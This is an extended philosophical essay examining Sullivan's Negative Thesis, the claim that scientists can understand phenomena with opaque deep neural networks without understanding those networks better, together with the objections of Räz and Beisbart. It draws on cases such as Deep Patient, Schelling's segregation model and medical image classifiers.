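# The Negative Thesis: whether scientists must understand deep neural networks better in order to understand the world with them

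## What the Negative Thesis says and does not say

The Negative Thesis is a claim in the philosophy of science about machine learning, the practice of building computer models by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. The claim is roughly that scientists can use these models to understand something in the world, such as a disease or the climate, without understanding the models any better than they do today. It matters most for deep neural networks, models that predict many things well but have inner workings that are very hard to follow.

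A much-discussed example is Deep Patient, a system from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. In *Deep Patient* (2016), Miotto, Li and colleagues trained it on the electronic health records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases. The journalist Will Knight, in *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that it found patterns in the records without instruction from experts. It did well even on schizophrenia, which physicians find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the team, admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), quotes that remark and asks whether anyone can still gain understanding from the model.

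A psychiatrist might have such a network and want to know what causes schizophrenia. The network predicts who will fall ill more accurately than she does, but nobody can tell her how. Sullivan argues that this ignorance is not the main thing limiting what she can learn about the disease. It is natural to expect it to limit her, because it is hard to see what she could learn about the illness from the model if she cannot say how it gets from a patient's record to a prediction.

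### What a deep neural network is

A deep neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input layer holds numbers that describe a case: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or the entries in a medical record. Each unit in the next layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. In symbols, the output of one unit is

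a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. The results become the input of the following layer, and so on until the output layer delivers an answer, such as a probability of disease. The curve σ must not be a straight line, because a chain of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and piling up layers would then gain nothing. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A deep network has several of them, sometimes hundreds.

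The people who build a network choose the number of layers and units, the activation function and the way the data enter. They do not choose the weights. Training does that. The weights usually start at random values. The network computes its outputs for a batch of examples whose correct answers are on file, a procedure called backpropagation works out how far each weight contributed to the error, and a second procedure, gradient descent, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. After a great many rounds the weights settle. (Deep Patient's summaries of patients came from a variant without correct answers, in which training rewards a network for rebuilding records from damaged copies.)

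A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so success on them proves little. Researchers therefore measure how well the trained network does on data kept out of training, called the test set. Success on such data is called generalisation. Passing the test supports predictions about further cases only if a model that fits a sufficiently large set of examples well will also fit new ones, an assumption Sullivan calls the inductive learning hypothesis. The new examples also need to resemble the old ones, so a test on one hospital's patients is evidence of how well the network works only for similar patients.

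A small network that sorts pictures of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, already has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. Sullivan mentions hundreds of millions of connections, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) speaks of networks with billions of parameters. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat the calculation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore calls networks structurally transparent, but adds that their inner workings elude understanding. People lack a description, short enough to reason with, of what all those weights together do with the information that goes in. Philosophers call this opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adopts the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned.

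### Understanding of a model and understanding with a model

The dispute is about how understanding of a model relates to understanding with a model. Understanding of a model is knowing how the model itself works, while understanding with a model is using it to understand something else. For example, we might learn which entries in a patient's record raised Deep Patient's score and how its layers combined them. That would explain the model's output, but it would not yet explain why the patient developed schizophrenia.

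Someone can clearly understand a model without understanding the world with it. An engineer may know every line of a simulation and have no idea whether anything in the world behaves like it, and Sullivan points out that someone who only wants to explain how a model is implemented need not know how it maps on to the world. The controversy is over whether someone can understand the world with a model while hardly understanding the model.

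A feature in Scientific American describes a case, imagined by the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi, that shows why people doubt the Negative Thesis. A network is trained on old mammograms, labelled according to which women later developed breast cancer. It then flags the tissue of an apparently healthy woman, perhaps because it has become sensitive to markers of cancer that no physician knows about. Her doctors would have a useful warning. But a cancer researcher would want to know what the markers are, and extracting them from the network's weights looks very much like coming to understand the network. A defender of the Negative Thesis has to say either that researchers can learn about the cancer without extracting the markers, or that existing methods can extract them well enough.

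The Negative Thesis is about what human scientists understand, and its truth does not depend on whether networks themselves understand anything. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often do, though in a way that falls short of the scientific ideal.

### The two theses

The argument is Sullivan's, but the name is not. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), reconstructed her position as a pair of claims in order to attack one of them, and the labels and the wording are theirs. In close paraphrase:

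- Negative Thesis: scientists who want to understand phenomena with machine learning models need no better understanding of how those models work than they currently have.
- Positive Thesis: scientists who want to understand phenomena with machine learning models need models that have a suitable link to those phenomena.

The link in the Positive Thesis depends on evidence. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty", and she holds that it keeps scientists from understanding the world with networks far more than opacity does. Räz and Beisbart do not challenge the Positive Thesis. They reject the Negative Thesis if "understanding" means grasping why something happens, and find it tenable but not very interesting if the word means something weaker.

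In the slides of a talk, *Link Uncertainty and ML*, Sullivan contrasts two hypotheses about complex and opaque models. The "Opacity Hypothesis" is that they cannot enable understanding of phenomena because their workings are opaque, and the "Link Uncertainty Hypothesis" is that they fail to do so when the link is uncertain. Sullivan argues against the Opacity Hypothesis, but her critics Räz and Beisbart hold a less extreme view. They think that opaque models yield some understanding, but that scientists would have to understand the networks better to gain the more demanding kind.

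To keep track of three important features of the Negative Thesis's wording, it helps to treat understanding of networks as an amount on a single scale. This is a crude simplification, because someone can know a lot about how training works and nothing about what a particular network has learned. Let n be the amount of understanding scientists have now, and r the amount they need in order to understand a phenomenon with a network. The Negative Thesis is then the claim that r is no greater than n.

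The word "currently" ties the thesis to a date. Sullivan's paper appeared in its final form in March 2022, and n has changed since. If researchers learn more about networks, n rises, and a thesis that was false in 2022 may become true even though nobody has refuted an argument. But n can also fall, because scientists switch to larger and newer networks, which they may understand less well than the ones they used before. Anyone who defends or attacks the thesis in 2026 therefore needs to say how well scientists understand networks in 2026.

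The thesis also concerns what is necessary. It is compatible with the view that a better understanding of networks would be welcome, would speed up research or would prevent mistakes. It does not claim that present understanding is enough on its own, since the link is also needed. Read strictly, the thesis only denies a necessity, so it could be established by one phenomenon that scientists have come to understand with a network they understand no better than usual. But Räz and Beisbart also state the thesis more loosely, as the claim that poor understanding of networks does not much limit their use in understanding the world, and a single success would not show that. They hold that a single network with which scientists could understand more, if they understood it better, is enough for their case against the thesis. An example therefore settles little until whoever offers it has made clear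 which reading of the thesis and which standard of proof they are using.

Finally, the thesis is not about maximal understanding. Almost any further knowledge about an instrument lets its user get more out of it, so if r stood for the amount needed to understand a phenomenon as fully as possible, the thesis would be trivially false. Räz and Beisbart set that reading aside. Nobody has fixed exactly what degree of understanding is at issue instead. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart says that he is concerned with a rather low degree and leaves the threshold implicit. That seems acceptable as long as both sides have roughly the same degree in mind, but some apparent disagreements about r may be disagreements about how much understanding of the phenomenon is worth having.

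### The stronger version, and what the thesis leaves open

Some of Sullivan's sentences go further than the Negative Thesis. Early in the paper, Sullivan writes that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". Read on its own, this suggests that scientists need not understand the model at all, so r is zero. Räz and Beisbart notice this stronger version and point out that if their argument refutes the weaker version, it also refutes the stronger one. They are right, since an r greater than n is also greater than zero.

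Sullivan probably does not hold the stronger version. She concludes that opaque models can provide understanding as long as they are not black boxes at the highest level, meaning that people know more about them than which inputs go with which outputs. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, she adds that scientists must know the general task that a model performs. She thinks scientists generally already know enough of this kind about actual machine learning models, which makes r small but not zero.

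Her later work raises r further in some cases. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that greater inductive risk, the risk of doing harm by accepting a mistaken result, calls for more transparency. If so, r depends on the stakes as well as on the kind of understanding, and the Negative Thesis could hold for a network that sorts galaxies but fail for a similar one that recommends surgery. The more charitable version of the thesis to discuss is the one that includes "currently".

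That version does not imply that every network gives understanding. Sullivan grants that many networks, like one that reads handwritten digits, may be mere predictive tools to which no explanatory question applies. She claims that when understanding fails, opacity is not to blame. The thesis also does not settle when people should rely on a prediction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, told Quanta Magazine that trusting a prediction requires understanding how all the computations work. Someone could agree with her about trust, and refuse to treat a patient based on an opaque network's prediction, while accepting the Negative Thesis about what researchers can learn with that network.

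### Four claims that are easily confused

Dudley's remark about not knowing how the models work is a remark about the state of knowledge at the time. It is a short step from there to the idea that nobody ever will know, and another short step to the idea that science with such models must be blind. These are separate claims, and each needs its own argument. Together with the two theses there are four to keep apart:

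- The impossibility claim: scientists cannot understand deep neural networks, now or later.
- The present-ignorance claim: scientists understand deep neural networks poorly at present.
- The Negative Thesis: to understand phenomena with networks, scientists need not understand the networks better than they now do.
- The Positive Thesis: to understand phenomena with networks, scientists need a suitable link between network and phenomenon.

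The impossibility claim has serious defenders, including the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) presents his view that the functions between the layers are so nonlinear and complex that no human can really interpret them. The present-ignorance claim is more modest and much more widely shared. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes this claim when it describes the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. The impossibility claim implies the present-ignorance claim, but not the reverse, because an unsolved problem may have a solution.

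Neither of them implies anything about the Negative Thesis. Sullivan and her critics agree that scientists do not understand networks very well, but they draw opposite conclusions about what this means for the study of diseases or the weather. The thesis would hardly be worth stating if scientists already understood networks very well, because n would then be large enough that nobody would worry about whether r exceeds it.

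The Positive Thesis does not imply the Negative Thesis either, although Sullivan's paper presents them together. A witness in court must have had a clear view of the events and must be telling the truth. Showing that verdicts went wrong when witnesses had a poor view does not show that honesty is unimportant. Similarly, cases in which a weak link spoiled the understanding leave open whether scientists also need to understand the model. Räz and Beisbart make this point to caution against reading too much into Sullivan's examples.

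We can combine the impossibility claim with the Negative Thesis by adding a third quantity, c, to the crude scale. This ceiling is the greatest understanding of networks that scientists could ever reach. There are then three possibilities.

If r is no greater than n, the Negative Thesis is true, and the height of the ceiling makes no difference to the study of the world. Suppose Humphreys is right that no human will ever follow what goes on between the layers. This would not limit what the psychiatrist can learn about schizophrenia, because she already knows what she needs to know about her network. It would still be bad news for people who study networks for their own sake.

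If r is greater than n but not greater than c, the Negative Thesis is false. Scientists cannot yet understand the phenomenon with the network, but they will be able to once research on networks has advanced far enough.

If r is greater than c, the Negative Thesis is false and the limit is permanent. People seem to fear this combination when they call networks black boxes. To establish it, one must show that scientists will always fall short of the particular understanding that the phenomenon demands. It may well be true that nobody will ever understand a large network completely, but the ceiling might still be high enough for the psychiatrist's purpose. Even if it isn't, the limit applies only to what scientists can understand with networks. They could still use clinical trials, experiments and ordinary theories, and might discover the causes of schizophrenia that way.

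Which of the three is true may differ from one kind of understanding to another, since r does. If the Negative Thesis is true, scientists who want to understand the world with the networks they have should put their effort into evidence that connects those networks to the world. If it is false, research into how networks work is part of research into disease or climate. Whether the thesis is true also matters to the demand that networks in science be explainable. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge (2025) asks why anyone would want to explain models that are already so successful. One possible reply is that scientists cannot otherwise understand the world with them, but that reply is available only if the Negative Thesis is false.

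## The argument for the thesis

Many philosophers of science hold that simple, idealised models give more understanding than complex ones. Scientists can work with a simple model more easily, and they can change one assumption and see what follows, so they learn what makes a difference to the outcome. It also seems that they must understand how a model works before they can understand anything else with it. Sullivan starts from this view because, if it is right, it is odd that many scientists are turning from models they can follow to networks they cannot. Sullivan thinks the view is mistaken about what makes a model good for understanding, and not that these scientists are giving up understanding to get better predictions.

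She does not number the steps of her argument, but it has four main premises:

1. What scientists do not know about a network is its implementation, that is, how it carries out its task.
2. Not knowing a model's implementation does not stop scientists from understanding the world with it, provided they know the task at a higher level.
3. Scientists do know networks at a higher level, because they know how they trained and tested them and can probe the finished product.
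4. Equally opaque networks give different amounts of understanding, and the amount depends on how good the evidence is that links the network to its target system.

Sullivan argues in premises 1 to 3 that opacity is harmless. In premise 4 she offers another explanation for the cases in which understanding fails. She concludes that weak links, not opacity, are the main obstacle to understanding, and the Negative Thesis comes from this conclusion.

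For Sullivan, an algorithm explains something only when someone uses it to answer a question, and how much they need to know about the algorithm depends on the question. Someone who asks how a network works clearly needs to look inside it, but this is less clear for someone who asks how a disease could arise or why it does.

### Why an unknown implementation can be harmless

A part of a model is an implementation black box if people know what task it performs but not how. Sullivan's simplest example is the factorial function. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040.

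A computer can calculate 7! in at least two ways. A recursive procedure uses the fact that n! = n × (n − 1)!. To find 7!, it sets up 7 × 6!; to find 6!, it sets up 6 × 5!; and so on down to 1!, which is 1. It starts multiplying only after it reaches 1!, working back up through 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720 to 5,040. An iterative procedure multiplies as it goes. It keeps a running product and a counter, both starting at 1. At each step, it multiplies the product by the counter and then adds 1 to the counter. When the counter passes 7, the product is 5,040.

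Suppose a climate model needs to compute factorials. A climatologist who uses the model to explain a pattern of rainfall need not know whether the programmer chose an iterative or a recursive procedure, because both give the same number. An engineer who wants to check the state of the calculation halfway through does need to know, and would choose the iterative procedure. Sullivan allows for cases like the engineer's, where the question is about the program itself.

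The climatologist knows what a factorial is. If she didn't, and had only a box that turned 7 into 5,040, she would understand much less. How harmful a black box is therefore depends partly on what its user already knows.

Sullivan's longer example is the model of segregation that Thomas Schelling worked out by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). In her version, two kinds of coin lie on a grid with some empty squares. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays where it is if at least three of them are of its own kind. The moves continue until no coin has to move, and by then the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

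Schelling's own first checkerboard run used a stricter threshold of one half. He scattered 138 pieces at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, and 43 of them had too few neighbours of their own kind. At the start, pieces of one kind had on average 53% like neighbours, and pieces of the other kind had 46%. In one of the final arrangements, these figures were about 83% and 80%. Schelling also found that moving the pieces in a different order changed the particular arrangement a great deal but its general character very little.

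That finding supports premise 2. We can understand how mild preferences could segregate a town without following the path of any one coin. It also doesn't matter which programming language the modeller used, or whether they used a computer at all. Sullivan claims that opening this black box adds nothing to our understanding of segregation.

Sullivan says that the details would matter if they changed the result, so somebody has to know that they don't. A short proof shows this for the factorial, and people know it for Schelling's board because they have tried different orders and programs. But *The Schelling model of segregation*, an online implementation, shows that an apparently small change, using a different criterion for accepting a new home, can change the outcome dramatically. Sullivan could reply that the criterion belongs to the rule, and that anyone who uses the model has to know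 the rule. This seems right, but then premise 2 is only useful to people who can tell which parts of a model are the rule and which are implementation.

Knowing the rule is also not quite enough to understand how mild preferences produce segregation. A user has to notice that each move tends to cause more moves, because a coin that moves makes its old neighbourhood less attractive to its own kind and its new one less attractive to the other kind. Sullivan seems to accept this, since she asks that an explanation identify the key mechanism behind the algorithm. So a user of Schelling's model has to know something about how it works beyond its task, though far less than the path of every coin.

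### The link between Schelling's model and real cities

Schelling's model offers a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce segregation. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also need evidence that people move house because of preferences like those the model assigns to its coins. Without that evidence, the model has high link uncertainty, Sullivan's term for the extent to which scientists lack empirical support for the claim that the causes or dependencies in a model also operate in its target system. Link uncertainty depends on the amount, kind and quality of the evidence, and each field has its own standards for what is good enough. In Schelling's case, the uncertainty shrinks if researchers find that preferences drive people's moves and find no other cause that overrides those preferences.

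According to Sullivan, no such evidence existed in 1971, so the model could not yet explain any real city's segregation. She credits William Clark with reducing the uncertainty two decades later. He tested the model in *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991). A year later, in *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context*, he concluded that people's stated preference for their own group and their habit of moving only short distances would together probably keep American cities as separated as they were. Sullivan calls this evidence limited.

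A later paper, *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008), describes a survey of these preferences. People in Los Angeles filled in a map of their ideal neighbourhood, placing households from four ethnic groups around their own home. The share who gave at least three of the eight nearest houses to their own group was 60% among black respondents, 66% among Hispanic, 72% among white and 75% among Asian respondents. The 30% rule also requires three out of eight. But the respondents were describing an ideal, while a coin moves when its share of similar neighbours falls below a minimum. A woman might like to have three neighbours of her own group and still not move if she had only one.

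There is a more serious gap between showing that preferences could sustain segregation and showing that they do so in real cities. Clark and Fossett acknowledge that researchers have trouble separating the effects of preferences from those of housing discrimination in real cities. They say that researchers have therefore recently turned to asking whether preferences could plausibly sustain segregation without discrimination, which is still a question about what is possible. Schelling deliberately left organised discrimination out of his analysis. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring online note, flatly denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

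So a good deal of link uncertainty probably remains. If anything, this helps Sullivan's argument, because it shows that transparency achieves little without a link. Anyone can fully understand the rule in five minutes, but researchers still disagree about how much of the segregation in American cities it explains.

### What modellers know about their networks

Sullivan accepts that a black box at the highest level rules out understanding. If scientists knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, they could not use it to explain segregation. Premise 3 is her claim that deep neural networks are not black boxes at this level.

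Besides designing the network, modellers follow statistical guidelines, such as making sure that the training and test data have similar distributions. They also try to keep the network from merely memorising oddities of the training examples. One method is dropout, in which the program ignores a random selection of units or weights during training. Modellers know in general terms what kind of procedure they have run and how well the trained network does on new cases, although they cannot foresee which data will matter most or say why training produced the weights it did.

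Scientists can also probe a network after training. In a well-known example, researchers found that a network for telling dogs from wolves relied on the snow in the background, which is a good reason not to use it. Sullivan thinks that such indirect tests, together with knowledge of the training, give scientists enough high-level knowledge to begin understanding the world with a network. Her critics dispute both how much scientists can learn from such tests and whether a trained network resembles the factorial function.

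In a footnote, Sullivan considers an objection to premise 3. Modellers' knowledge of training applies to nearly every network, whether it deals with skin or schizophrenia, so it may seem to have no bearing on any particular phenomenon. She replies that the core of Schelling's model is just as general, since it fits any sort of clustering, and that this is why it can offer a possible explanation of segregation. The reply isn't fully convincing. Schelling's rule includes a preference about neighbours that real people might have, but nothing in a patient corresponds to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Sullivan herself says that pointing to gradient descent does not explain why certain medical indicators go with a disease, because, she thinks, a link is missing.

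### Three networks with different links

To support premise 4, Sullivan compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

The first is Deep Patient. Miotto and colleagues used test patients' records up to the end of 2013 to predict which of 78 diseases doctors would newly diagnose in 2014. The network condensed each patient's record into 500 numbers. A separate program called a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, then used those numbers to predict the patient's risk of each disease.

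Sullivan reports a 15% gain in predictive accuracy, which is the rise from 80.5% with random forests that worked from the raw records to 92.9%. High accuracy is easy to reach here because most patients do not develop most diseases in a given year, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. A more informative measure is the chance that a patient who develops the disease gets a higher score than one who doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average this rose from 0.659 to 0.773, and for schizophrenia from 0.791 to 0.853.

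Deep Patient did badly on some diseases that seem easy to predict, including diabetes without complications, where it scored below 0.6. Miotto and colleagues plausibly blamed the input data, which included how many times each patient took a laboratory test but not the results. Doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so healthy people take the tests too, and the number of tests does little to show who will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the system partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than the development of disease. The link uncertainty here is that a pattern in the records may reflect how a hospital works rather than what makes people ill. She thinks clinical trials, long-term studies of patients and further statistical models could reduce this uncertainty. Until then, Deep Patient provides correlations worth investigating, but it does not explain why anyone falls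 ill.

Her second case is a network that Andre Esteva and colleagues presented in 2017 for recognising skin cancer, including melanoma, in photographs. According to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, the network first learned to sort 1.28 million ordinary images into 1,000 classes, and the researchers then adjusted it with 129,450 images of skin. Sullivan mentions their claim that it outperformed dermatologists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists 21 dermatologists in the comparison and rates the result as "comparable". In sorting images into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a tumour), the network was right 72.1% of the time and the dermatologists 65.78%. With nine classes they were nearly equal, at 55.4% and 54.15%. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional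 neural network* adds that the team did not release its data, so others could not reproduce the result.

Here Sullivan sees much less link uncertainty. Doctors have long known that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, and they rely on it when they decide what to do first. She concludes that the network can help them understand why certain moles need a biopsy and explain this to patients. Some uncertainty remains because the training images showed mostly white skin and the network is unreliable on other skin. Sullivan thinks doctors can still gain understanding with the network, but about a narrower population.

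The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Wang and Kosinski describe it in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018). Their photographs came from dating websites and showed only white Americans. Given five images each of two people, one who identified as gay and one who identified as straight, the network had to classify which was which. Sullivan gives its success rate as 91% for men and 83% for women, compared with 50% for random guessing. These rates are for pairs, so they do not mean that the network would correctly label 91% of the men in a crowd.

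The team also wanted to support a theory that unusual exposure to certain hormones in the womb leads to same-sex attraction, and should also give gay men and lesbians facial features less typical of their sex. Sullivan considers the link uncertainty here vast. Wang and Kosinski themselves noted that the network used differences in grooming and in how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. The study also treated orientation as fixed and binary, and assumed that people who are openly gay online represent all gay people. Finally, other research counts against the hormone theory, or against the claim that faces reveal such traits, so the problem is more than a lack of evidence for the link.

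Kosinski and Wang say in *Author Note* that two other teams have replicated the study with their own data. The replications make the predictions more credible but don't support the theory about hormones. If gay and straight people tend to present themselves differently in photographs, a second set of photographs will show the difference too.

### What the comparison can establish

If the three networks are equally opaque, opacity cannot explain why one gives more understanding than another. Something else must matter, and link uncertainty is a good candidate. This is a reasonable argument for the Positive Thesis, but it does not show that opacity is irrelevant. Similarly, if a verdict is wrong because a witness had a poor view, it does not follow that a witness's honesty is unimportant.

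Some invented numbers make the problem more precise. Let L be the strength of the link, M how well scientists understand the model, and U how much they understand with it, each between 0 and 1. On one hypothesis, U depends only on the link, and U = L. On another, it depends on both, and U = L × M. Suppose M is 0.5 for all three networks, and L is 0.2 for the face network, 0.5 for Deep Patient and 0.9 for the melanoma network. Then U is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on the first hypothesis, and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45 on the second. Both hypotheses put the networks in the same order, so the order gives us no reason to prefer either. We can tell them apart only by changing M. If M rises to 0.8, U stays the same on the first hypothesis but rises to 0.16, 0.4 and 0.72 on the second.

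Sullivan may also not have held everything else fixed. She offers no measure of opacity, and her cases may differ in how opaque the models are. A doctor can check whether the part of a photograph that most affected a network's answer contains a mole. It is harder to make sense of 500 numbers that summarise a hospital record and then pass through a forest of decision trees. Her questions also differ in difficulty. She asks why people develop diseases, why a mole needs a biopsy, and where sexual orientation comes from. The biopsy question is by far the easiest, and doctors could say a lot in answer to it before they had any network. The melanoma case may therefore succeed partly because its question is easier.

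A better test would keep the network, the question and the evidence for the link the same, and vary only how well people understand the network. For example, two groups of dermatologists could study the same classifier with the same medical literature. One group would also get a correct account of which features the classifier uses and how it combines them, in more detail than anyone has now. If that group could explain no more about skin cancer than the other, that would be evidence that better understanding of the network is unnecessary, at least for that question. If it could explain more, that would count against the looser version of the Negative Thesis, which says that poor understanding of networks hardly limits what scientists can learn with them.

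It is hard to vary knowledge of how the network works separately from evidence about the link, because an account of which features the classifier uses may itself be evidence about the link. In the face case, people know the link to hormones is weak partly because they know the network uses grooming. Researchers would have to give both groups any such evidence, but tell only one group how the network combines the features.

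Sullivan makes a comparison of the right form, but only for Schelling's model. She imagines the same link with and without knowledge of the coins' individual moves, and finds no difference in understanding. This result extends to networks only if what people don't know about a network is as unimportant as the path of one coin. The three cases cannot show whether it is, so the argument for the Negative Thesis has to rest on premises 1 to 3.

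Premise 4 gives the argument more support if the Negative Thesis is read strictly, because a single success with a poorly understood network would then be enough to establish it. If the melanoma classifier gives doctors understanding of skin cancer, Sullivan doesn't need the other two cases. But the argument then depends heavily on what the doctors have come to understand. Knowing that moles of a certain appearance are often malignant helps doctors decide which ones to biopsy, but it is not the same as knowing why those moles are malignant.

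### Whether the network does any of the explaining

One worry Sullivan raises about her own argument is that the digit reader may have no explanatory question to answer. She replies that opacity is not the reason, and adds that even in this case neuroscientists ask how such networks learn differently from people. Her point about opacity is fair, but it leaves open how many of the networks scientists actually use answer explanatory questions.

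She also worries that all the understanding might come from the outside evidence. If researchers followed up a pattern from Deep Patient, ran clinical trials and discovered a cause of schizophrenia, it might seem that they understood the disease because of the trials and no longer needed the network.

Sullivan answers that a model still explains after the link between it and the phenomenon is secure, and Schelling's model supports her answer. It shows how mild preferences about neighbours, acted on by thousands of households, can produce stark segregation. We could not learn this from surveys of those preferences alone, and we can follow how the model produces the result. It is much harder to say what Deep Patient would add once the trials were over. Sullivan suggests that physicians could use it, along with the evidence, to explain patients' risk factors to them. But if the trials have already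 identified the risk factors, the network seems to add only a calculation of how high a particular patient's risk is. To learn more from it, physicians would need to know how it combines the factors, which they cannot see because the network is opaque.

Her second defence is that even if scientists discard models once they have better evidence, they still did not need more insight into how the model works. That is correct, but it weakens the thesis considerably. A detective can follow a stranger's tip to a culprit without knowing how the stranger came by it, because the detective will find her own evidence. Scientists can likewise learn from a network where to look without understanding the network any better, but their understanding of the disease then comes from the trials.

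## Whether a trained network is a harmless black box

Räz and Beisbart accept that a climatologist can ignore how her program computes factorials. But they deny that a trained network is like the factorial routine, and they also deny that the usual ways of probing a network make up for the difference. If they are right about both, scientists lack the high-level knowledge of networks that Sullivan credits them with.

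### The function that a digit reader computes

Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Researchers usually train such networks on a collection called MNIST, which has 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pixel is either black or white. An image then amounts to 784 choices between two options, and the number of possible images is

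2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶.

The labels cover 70,000 of these possible images. If eight billion people each labelled one image per second for a hundred years, they would label about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, still a vanishingly small share. Most of the possible images are meaningless speckle, and Räz and Beisbart point out that only a tiny subset show a digit. But even that subset is far too large to label by hand, and it is probably very hard to say exactly which images belong to it.

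The true classifier, f, assigns each image the digit that a competent reader would see in it. The learned function, f̂, assigns each image the trained network's answer. Some networks match f on more than 99% of the test images. If a network is an implementation black box like the factorial routine, people should know which function it implements. Räz and Beisbart argue that nobody knows f or f̂ the way people know n!.

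People who know n! have a short rule that covers every case. Someone who has never worked out 8! can use the rule to get 40,320 and to predict that 9! will be nine times as large. Nobody has such a rule for f. People can see that an image shows a 4, but they cannot write down what makes it a 4, so they can only find more values of f by looking at more images one at a time.

The network's weights completely describe the learned function f̂, but even the small digit reader described earlier has far too many of them for anyone to reason with. Researchers sometimes cannot predict how f̂ will respond to a slight change in the image. They know that f̂ is close to f on the test images, but they have no rule for f, so this doesn't give them a rule for f̂. Räz and Beisbart also doubt that the network "implements" f̂ at all. The function f̂ is just the record of what the network does with each input,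 and nobody specified it beforehand.

If anything, the digit example favours Sullivan's view, because people can already recognise a 4. No psychiatrist can tell from a hospital record that the patient will develop schizophrenia next year. She knows f only for past patients, from what later happened to them. A programmer who writes a factorial routine already knows the function it computes, but scientists who train a network on medical records hope it will learn a pattern they don't know. Any such pattern is part of f̂, so if f̂ is a mere implementation detail, the pattern is too.

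Räz and Beisbart think the comparison with Schelling's checkerboard fails too. Schelling chose the rule for moving the coins, and it expresses a simple story about people who leave when their group is clearly in the minority. A user can therefore reason about the model to some extent without running it. For example, with a stricter threshold, more coins will meet the condition for moving at the start. In a network, training sets the weights, and no comparable story sums them up. If we doubled one weight, we would have to run the network to find out how its answers changed.

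Sullivan herself notes that modellers have less control over a network than over Schelling's model, but she doesn't think this prevents understanding. Räz and Beisbart concede that there are general accounts of how some networks classify images, but argue that the details are too complicated for people to reason with. They also argue that the details matter because an inefficient network takes longer to run. This is true but seems irrelevant, since a slow factorial routine harms the climatologist's understanding no more than a fast one does.

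### Whether it is enough to know the task

A distinction in Shech and Tamir's *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023) helps locate the disagreement. Some details of a model matter no more than the color of a map's ink, which Shech and Tamir call implementation irrelevance. Other details are more like the map's topology, meaning which places it connects to which, and nobody can dismiss these in advance. In a network that reads digits, the programming language is an irrelevant detail, but which strokes raise the score for a 7, and how they combine, are features of the function that the network approximates.

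Shech and Tamir think that studying what a network's hidden layers have learned can improve scientists' understanding of the phenomenon. They do not conclude that scientists must always know the features of the approximated function. Those features can also be irrelevant to a particular question, which they call functionally approximate irrelevance.

In her reply, Sullivan denies that there is a difference in kind, and this gives her the best answer to Räz and Beisbart. She imagines a program whose highest-level task is to draw a subway map. Some of its sub-steps work out how the stations connect, and these have sub-steps of their own. The map must get the connections right to represent the subway, but how the program computes and expresses them is a matter of implementation, and the same goes for the task of every lower-level step.

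On this view, a trained network's general task is something like classifying digits or predicting a disease, and everything about how the network does it, including its learned weights, is implementation.

This meets the objection as Räz and Beisbart state it. Sullivan's argument does not require anyone to know f or f̂ as well as they know n!, only to know what the network is for. However, "compute the factorial" describes a task much more completely than "classify digits" does. It fixes the right output for every input, so two programs that carry it out never disagree, whereas networks can classify digits more or less well. If two networks each misread 100 of the 10,000 test images and have no errors in common, they disagree about 200 of those images, and they may disagree about a great many outside the test set.

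In her original paper, Sullivan wrote that the exact implementation is often unimportant "as long as the inputs and outputs remain the same". Two networks with the same task usually do not meet this condition. Her reply therefore applies the word "implementation" to cases well beyond the examples that made not knowing the implementation seem harmless.

Whether it is enough to know the task depends on the question, as Sullivan would expect. Someone who asks whether a machine can distinguish digits from pixels alone needs only the task and the test results. But knowing that a network classifies digits doesn't tell someone what distinguishes a handwritten 4 from a 9, and knowing that another predicts schizophrenia doesn't tell a psychiatrist which entries in a record go with later schizophrenia. Both people need to know something about f̂, roughly which features of the input the network uses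 and how it combines them, but far less than all the weights.

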